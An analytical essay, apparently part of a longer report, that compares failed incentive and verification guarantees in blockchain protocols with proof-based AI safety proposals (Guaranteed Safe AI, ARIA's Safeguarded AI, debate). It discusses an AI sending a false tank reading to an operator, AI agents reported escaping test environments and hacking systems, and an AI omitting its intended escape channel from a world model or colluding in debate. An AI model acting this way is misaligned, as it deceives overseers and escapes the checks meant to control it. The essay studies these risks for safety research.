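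The security firm SlowMist had listed 2,328 incidents by late October 2026, with labels such as "Smart Contract Vulnerability" and "Private Key Leak". Those labels don't show whether the target had a proved guarantee or which of the guarantee's assumptions failed.

Quiet deviations are largely missing from databases of hacks. Zhou and colleagues recorded no incidents in the consensus layer, the part of a blockchain where miners or validators agree on blocks, although F2Pool was manipulating Ethereum's timestamps during part of the period they studied. They mention evidence of such behaviour and suspect that more incidents remain undiscovered, since no public tool could detect them comprehensively. A database of hacks would also leave out a television company that withheld a station from the FCC, or an advertising exchange that misstated a price.

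*Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (2019) found much less exploitation on Ethereum than the best-known thefts suggested. In *Why smart contracts reported as vulnerable were not exploited*, seven detection tools flagged 4,364 of 136,969 contracts as vulnerable, but about 75% of those were not exploitable, so the number of flagged contracts is a poor measure of how many failed.

### Losses at audited and verified protocols

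One comparison also counts the protocols that were not attacked. Zhou and colleagues matched their incidents to 776 protocols and found that attackers had hit 56 (7%). The rate was 4% for audited protocols (23 of 563) and 15% for unaudited ones (33 of 213).

Audits probably help, but this comparison can't show how much, because careful teams may be more likely to pay for one. The audit records date from June 2022, after the attacks, so some audits may have been a response to them. The rates also cover attacks of every kind, whether or not anyone had proved anything about incentives.

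Formal verification uses software to prove that code has a stated property, and its failures resemble those of incentive proofs. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, a decentralised exchange. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the firm had proved in 2022 that, in the affected type of pool, users' balances could never add up to more than the total supply of the pool's tokens, and nobody could create new tokens without adding assets. Neither property ruled out the error the attackers used.

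That error was in rounding. When a user asked for a certain amount of a token, the pool could round the amount down and charge slightly too little. This hardly matters in a large pool, but an error of one unit in a balance of ten is 10%, and the attackers made the balances very small. Certora later named two stronger properties that would have exposed the problem, one of which is that swapping a token for another and back should never leave the user with more than before.

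Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) adds that the firm's auditors had reported the same weakness in another type of Balancer pool in 2021. They could not tell whether it was exploitable and recorded its severity as "undetermined". When they reviewed the type of pool that attackers later drained, the mathematical code containing the error was out of scope.

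Compound lost over $80 million through a calculation error that, according to Zhang and colleagues, had survived formal verification and nine rounds of auditing. At MakerDAO, formal verification revealed a bug affecting what the project called the "fundamental invariant" of its Dai token, but only after the code had been in use for four years. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) reports that the firm later found the same bug within minutes on a laptop by fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs.

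The code may also be sound while something outside it fails. In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, even though its contract worked as designed. The contract relied on a single outside signer to confirm messages from other blockchains, and the attacker had compromised that signer, according to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026). Runtime Verification sells formal modelling, so it has an interest in the lesson it draws, but the reliance on one signer is a clear example of an assumption that code checks would miss.

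### The main cases compared

The table below classifies 25 guarantees using the five assumptions behind Vickrey's theorem. "Proved" means that a theorem covers the behaviour described, though not necessarily everything users hoped for.

| Guarantee | Proved or claimed | Assumption that failed | Theorem still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mining on Bitcoin | Claimed | Complete action set: miners can withhold blocks (no confirmed attack) | No theorem |
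| Honest timestamps on Ethereum | Claimed | Complete action set: F2Pool used false times | No theorem |
| Honest mining by small miners, tested on Monero | Proved | No outside payoffs: Qubic apparently had other interests | Yes |
| Ethereum's fee rules, for block producers | Proved | No outside payoffs: MEV | Yes |
| Ethereum's fee rules, for ordinary users | Proved | None known, except in demand spikes | Yes |
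| Ethereum validators, when messages arrive on time | Proved | None known | Yes |
| Secrecy of blocks held by relays | Claimed | Reliable operator and network: a relay had a bug | No theorem |
| FCC auction, for owners of one station | Proved | None known | Yes |
| FCC auction, for owners of several stations | Proved | Independent players: one owner controlled several | Yes |
| Google's second-price advertising auctions | Proved | Reliable operator and network: altered bids (alleged) | Yes |
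| Arbitrum's express-lane auction | Proved | No outside payoffs: losing bidders could buy access later | Yes |
| MakerDAO's collateral auctions | Claimed | Reliable operator and network: bids did not arrive | No theorem |
| Uniswap's price stays close to the market's | Proved | None known, apart from short delays | Yes |
| bZx's loans stay covered | Claimed | Complete action set: a borrower moved the price | No theorem |
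| Uniswap's time-averaged prices | Claimed | Reliable operator and network: validators know their turns ahead (no known attack) | No theorem |
| Mango's loans stay covered | Claimed | Complete action set: a borrower moved the price elsewhere | No theorem |
| UMA's vote on the Ukraine market | Claimed | Unclear | No theorem |
| Token voting at Steem | Claimed | No outside payoffs: exchanges voted with customers' tokens | No theorem |
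| Token voting at Beanstalk | Claimed | No outside payoffs: the attacker took the funds | No theorem |
| Token voting at Tornado Cash | Claimed | Complete action set: the attacker replaced approved code | No theorem |
| Token voting at Compound (Proposal 289) | Claimed | Disputed | No theorem |
| Token voting at BonkDAO | Claimed | No outside payoffs: the attacker took the treasury | No theorem |
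| Token voting at Arbitrum | Claimed | No side payments: a customer rented votes | No theorem |
| Quadratic funding at Gitcoin | Proved | Independent players: one donor can use many accounts | Yes |
| MAD-HTLC's time-locked payments | Proved | No side payments: miners can make private deals (no known attack) | Yes |

An assumption failed in 19 of the 25 rows. The cause was outside payoffs in six, incomplete action sets in five, unreliable operators or networks in four, players who did not act independently in two, and side payments in two. In two other rows the cause is unclear or disputed, and the remaining four guarantees have largely held.

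The thefts at Beanstalk and BonkDAO could also be classified under incomplete action sets, since the argument for token voting left those actions out. That would make incomplete action sets the largest group. The count for side payments may be low only because they are easy to hide.

All 11 theorems in the table remain true, but an assumption failed for seven of them (64%). This share can't be generalized to all proved guarantees, because the cases are not a random sample. Most attracted attention because somebody lost money or found a weakness, and the table omits thousands of uneventful auctions. All 14 claimed guarantees are associated with a failure or a dispute, but a claimed guarantee that worked would have had little chance of being included. Three of the four successes come from systems that researchers were studying partly because something else about them had gone wrong.

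Some failures that people feared did not happen. Azouvi and Hicks mention a Bitcoin pool that once held more than half of the network's computing power and then gave some of it up. They suggest that the pool may have feared that users would lose confidence, which would fit Nakamoto's argument that attackers would reduce their own wealth.

### AI and the time before an exploit

A mechanism that has run for years without an attack may be sound, or nobody may have looked hard enough for its flaws. Balancer's rounding error shows how long a known type of flaw can go unexploited. Trail of Bits explains that attackers have turned to such subtle errors because easier targets have become scarce. CertiK reports that a growing share of the contracts exploited through code flaws are more than a year old, which suggests that attackers are systematically returning to old code.

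After a theft from the lending and investment project PancakeBunny in May 2021, attackers took about two weeks to repeat it on three projects with similar code. Zhou and colleagues saw this delay as a sign that attackers did not yet have automated tools for finding similar targets.

AI makes that kind of search much easier. Wu and colleagues tested two tools that use language models to read a contract's source code. GPTScan, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, detected 134 of the 276 attacks in their dataset and raised false alarms on 54 of 441 applications believed to be sound. PMDetector, using GPT-4.1, detected 87 attacks and raised 13 false alarms. SmartCat, which doesn't use a language model, detected the most attacks, 139. It examines the attacker's own contract, so it can help only once that contract exists.

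These results understate what AI can do now, because both language models are several generations old. Some misses also had causes outside the models. In one case, GPTScan's filter discarded the faulty function because its name was not on a predefined list, so the language model never received it.

Better tools will probably shorten the time between the launch of a flawed contract and the first theft. Past years without an attack are then weaker evidence of safety, because flaws were harder to find in those years. Developers can run the same tools before launch, but that does not help users of older contracts that nobody can change.

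The effect will vary across the five assumptions because some of them concern facts that are not in any code. Nobody could have learned from Monero's code why Qubic attacked it, or from the FCC's auction software what a station owner could gain by withholding a station.

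## Proof-based safety for AI and the actions its models leave out

Some AI researchers want developers to prove, before switching on a powerful AI system, that it will not cause serious harm. This is a harder job for a proof than showing that an auction or a blockchain will work as intended. Protocol designers wanted proofs for a similar reason. Testing covers only the cases somebody tried, and an adversary can look for the others.

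### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this approach and gave it a general definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The developer supplies a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's internal workings.

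An appendix to the paper makes this precise. Let A be the set of actions open to the AI. A policy π is the rule by which the AI chooses actions from what it has observed. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the exact odds. A certificate that limits the risk of harm to δ then has the form

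P(harm under π) ≤ δ for every P that m allows

In the simplest case δ is zero, and the certificate covers every permitted action:

s′ is safe for every safe state s, every permitted a in A, and every next state s′ that m allows

Vickrey's theorem also holds "for every a in A", but it depends on what bidders want. This certificate covers what the AI can bring about, whatever its goals, so an outside payoff or a bribe to the AI cannot undermine it. The certificate does depend on A and m being complete. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate those effects where feasible. But the verifier takes the model as given, so it cannot check whether the developer has met this requirement.

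### A water tank and a false report

Suppose an AI system fills a 100-litre tank by opening or closing an inlet valve once a minute. The valve lets in at most 8 litres a minute, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. A program lets the AI open the valve only when the tank holds 90 litres or less, so a minute later the level is at most 98 litres. Above 90 litres, the program keeps the valve shut and the level cannot rise. The tank therefore never overflows, whichever permitted actions the AI chooses.

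The AI also sends status reports to a human operator, who controls a second valve that adds 20 litres a minute. The designers left the reports out of A because they are only text. If the tank holds 90 litres and the AI reports 40, the operator may open the second valve and overflow the tank. Training that rewarded full tanks could have produced the false report without any malice on the AI's part. The proof is still correct for the model, which doesn't include the reports or the operator.

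### Machines that demand a proof

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had gone further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence and that society should build machines that require it. Secure hardware would not act until it had checked a proof that the action met a formal specification. They called these arrangements "provable contracts" and described them as a generalisation of blockchain smart contracts.

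In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. Under their proposal, the design software, the chips running it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. They expected most of the deployed software to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify easily. AI would discover the algorithms and then rewrite them as code that comes with its own proof.

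Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". This is true of whatever the proof covers. Smart contracts already enforce their rules automatically, but that did not protect KelpDAO once an attacker had compromised its outside signer. A drone that checks a proof before flying would have a similar weakness, because it relies on sensors to know where it is and what is below it, much as a smart contract relies on an oracle for prices.

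### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argued that neither proposal would produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and engineers have only rough models of the physical world. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

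Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argued that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, a verifier would have to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Measuring the starting conditions is also difficult. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds described the biology these proposals need as "a thousand years of progress" away.

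Dickson added that a buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser but cannot easily check that the proof describes the machine they received. This is even harder for a chatbot's users, who never see the machine it runs on.

### Narrow tasks, cautious models and monitors

One commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposals included much easier tasks than simulating a body, such as preventing a synthesiser from making certain known pathogens or making a computer provably impossible to log into without a password. These are sensible goals, and some need little or no biology, but a list of known pathogens does not cover new ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also proposed a system that would verify the risk of any given sequence, and Dickson's objection does apply to that.

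Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British programme based on these ideas, replied that Dickson was wrong to describe the approach as promising a failure rate of zero. This is a fair defence of the 2024 proposal, which allows the specification and the guarantee to involve probabilities, but it is less convincing for Tegmark and Omohundro's. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for including doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

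(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 5,000. Somebody also has to estimate ε, and an estimate from ordinary use could be far too low for a system that looks for situations the model gets wrong, just as ordinary price movements were a poor guide to what a borrower could do to bZx's oracle.

A cautious model can cover some actions that nobody has listed. In the tank example, designers could assume that the operator may add up to 20 litres in any minute, for any reason. They could then fit a drain that removes 25 litres a minute, open it whenever the tank is more than half full, and keep the inlet shut while the drain is open. If the tank holds 50 litres or less, the level can rise to at most 50 + 8 + 20 = 78 litres in the next minute. Above 50 litres, it falls by at least 5 litres a minute. The tank can't overflow whatever the AI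 tells the operator, but it is now rarely much more than half full.

The new proof works because the second valve's maximum flow doesn't depend on what the operator believes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly, by allowing for a range of possible actions instead of predicting one. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's authors, asked how anyone could do this for an AI that might exploit human psychology. Designers could assume that people may do anything physically possible, but hardly any useful system would be provably safe under that assumption. A narrower range would again depend on a guess about what an AI could persuade people to do.

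Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system in use and switching to a trusted backup when observations contradict the model. The guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can reveal that the model is wrong, so another commenter on that reply went too far in saying that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But the backup has to act in time. In the original tank, a monitor could look for a rise of more than 8 litres in a minute. If the tank held 60 litres, the operator's extra water would trigger the alarm well before the tank was full, but if it held 90, the tank would overflow before the next reading. Flash loans left lenders with the same problem, since the borrower had finished before anyone could respond.

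Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers do not have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems whose safety is easy to verify. This argument works well against many general impossibility results. For example, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no finite verifier can certify every safe case of arbitrarily high complexity, but a developer can avoid the cases the verifier cannot handle.

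It is a weaker reply to another commenter on the same essay, who pointed out that proving what a program does is different from proving that it harms nothing else. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program might reach. bZx had this problem on a smaller scale when it relied on Uniswap's prices.

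Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the charge that the world is too complex. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs an accurate model of only one route to harm, whereas a guarantee has to cover all of them. The AI's own model may also be in a form that no human can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more persuasively, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit enough to dispute.

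### Where verified software still had bugs

Studies of verified software have found errors that remain even when the proofs are correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that let several computers work together as one, each with machine-checked proofs. Code review and testing still found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

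The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the "shim layer", the ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, according to a passage that Faria (2017) quoted in a mailing-list discussion of the study. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they spent more than eight months looking there. MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, explain that a specification can guarantee too little or too much, and that a verified program can depend on wrong assumptions about the unverified software around it.

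Fonseca and colleagues contrasted the verified protocols, in which they found no bugs, with unverified systems that had known bugs. This is evidence that the proofs were worth having. In the same discussion, Jones (2017) objected that the study did not make the fair comparison, which is between verification and other ways of improving software for the same cost.

For an AI system that acts in the world, the equivalent of the shim layer includes its sensors, its users and anything else its outputs can reach. Testing can still find errors there, as it did in these three systems. But while a programmer can read all the code between a verified program and the network, nobody has a complete description of how an AI system connects to society.

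### Cheap proofs and the pivot at ARIA

Writing the proofs used to be a serious obstacle too. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

AI is now making such proofs much easier to produce. The same call cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose language models had to write programs to meet 12,504 formal specifications and prove the programs correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. A small, trusted program can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

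These results reduce the old doubt about whether writing the proofs is practical. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the benchmark supplied the specifications and the models did not have to describe the physical world. There is no agreed statement of what it means for a chatbot to do no harm. In 2024 Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proving but argued that modelling and specification were harder, which looks right so far. AI can also draft models and search for missing cases, but it has no Lean-like checker to confirm that it has found them all.

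ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has had to deal with the same shift. It has put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, who launched the programme, had earlier co-invented the storage network Filecoin, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. They then changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that there was little point in funding a team to train specialised ones. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann judged that by May 2026 timely international agreement on gatekeepers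 had also become less likely. Without such agreement, a gatekeeper constrains only the developers who choose to use it.

The programme, which is due to end in 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity and on general tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Software is a sensible place to start because its behaviour is much easier to model than that of a human body.

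The revised plans also address incomplete models. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit carefully. In its call, ARIA planned for teams to spend six weeks building and verifying a system, and for a separate, paid team to then spend a week trying to break it. ARIA's claim in the call that defenders can win does not cover tricking employees, tampering with suppliers, misconfigured systems or signals that leak from hardware. ARIA cites an estimate that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so by that estimate most of the cost comes from attacks that a proof about the code would not prevent.

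### Debate as a mechanism

Training AI by debate is closer to an auction, because its guarantee depends on incentives. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. They hoped this would let people supervise AI on questions too hard to answer alone, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

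The paper supports this hope with a theorem from complexity theory. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether White can force a win from some position in a board game, and no judge could check every line of play. One debater claims that White can and chooses White's moves, while the other chooses Black's. The judge looks only at the final position, after, say, 60 moves. The first debater has a winning reply to every move if the claim is true, and otherwise the second can always stop White. A truthful debater who plays perfectly therefore wins, whatever the other does.

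In the theorem, a judge with limited time who hears one expert can settle the questions in NP, the class in which a correct "yes" has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

The theorem assumes perfect play, which is demanding because an honest debater might need an astronomical amount of computing to find the right move. It also assumes that the judge assesses the last step correctly, and it relies on the same assumptions as Vickrey's proof. Debaters can only make arguments, so they can't threaten the judge or tamper with the scoring. They must also be true opponents, even though both may be copies of one model. The game gives them no reason to cooperate, because one side's gain is the other's loss, but they might cooperate if both cared about something beyond the verdict,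 such as getting a harmful plan approved.

Trials with human debaters exposed a different problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was wrong but could only say that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest debater would say the same about a long argument that was sound, so the judge could not tell the two cases apart.

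Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras first tackled the computing problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing even if the opponent has vastly more. For some tasks, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. The theorems assume that the task follows a procedure, that a person could judge each step, and that the honest debater can carry out every step. They don't apply when the honest debater knows an answer but has no such procedure for defending it.

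*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses the hidden flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and one of them is wrong. An estimator that can't find the error can give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the prover can't find it either, it gains nothing on average by disputing any of these estimates. If the steps are treated as independent, the estimates give the whole argument only about a 37% chance of being sound, so the estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion without locating the flaw.

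The same arithmetic would cast doubt on an honest argument of 1,000 steps. The theorem therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the estimates are slightly off. It does not cover a true claim if the only known argument for it is long and fragile.

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. Roughgarden's theorem about private deals has the same gap. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues, lists what else a developer would have to show. The system must have become good at the debate game, it must not become much less honest after release, and its setting must tolerate some errors, which rules out tasks where one bad answer could be catastrophic.

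### How far the comparison with crypto goes

An AI system that a company runs on its own computers lacks several features that made blockchain protocols easy to attack. Strangers can't join anonymously, the developer knows how many copies are running, and nobody can borrow a billion dollars for a few seconds to outvote the others. The developer can also pause or retrain the system, whereas some of the contracts described earlier could not be altered. Ford and Böhme explicitly limited their argument to open systems, so it does not show that guarantees for a closed AI system must fail.

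Much of this protection weakens when an AI agent works on the open internet. The agent may be able to open accounts, pay people or pass tasks to other agents, and its developer may not have modelled any of those actions.

Outside payoffs and side payments accounted for eight of the 19 failed assumptions in the previous section's table. A certificate of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues propose avoids those failures on the AI's side because it makes no assumption about what the AI wants, but debate doesn't avoid them. Incomplete action sets accounted for another five failed assumptions and threaten both approaches.

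Omitted actions may be a harder problem for AI than for crypto. Blockchain designers had to worry about outsiders searching for profitable moves, but an AI system may do the searching itself, and training can reward whatever it finds. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. If a developer asks an AI to write the world model used to verify that same AI, a misbehaving one could leave out the channel it intends to use, much as Tornado Cash's attacker hid a function in a proposal.

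Crypto's designers also had many chances to learn from failure. After the bZx incidents, other lenders could change their oracles, and most losses were limited to the money in one protocol. AI developers can learn the same way from small failures, such as an agent getting around a restriction in a test. They can't count on learning from the catastrophic failures that guaranteed safe AI is meant to prevent, because the first one might leave no chance to correct the model.
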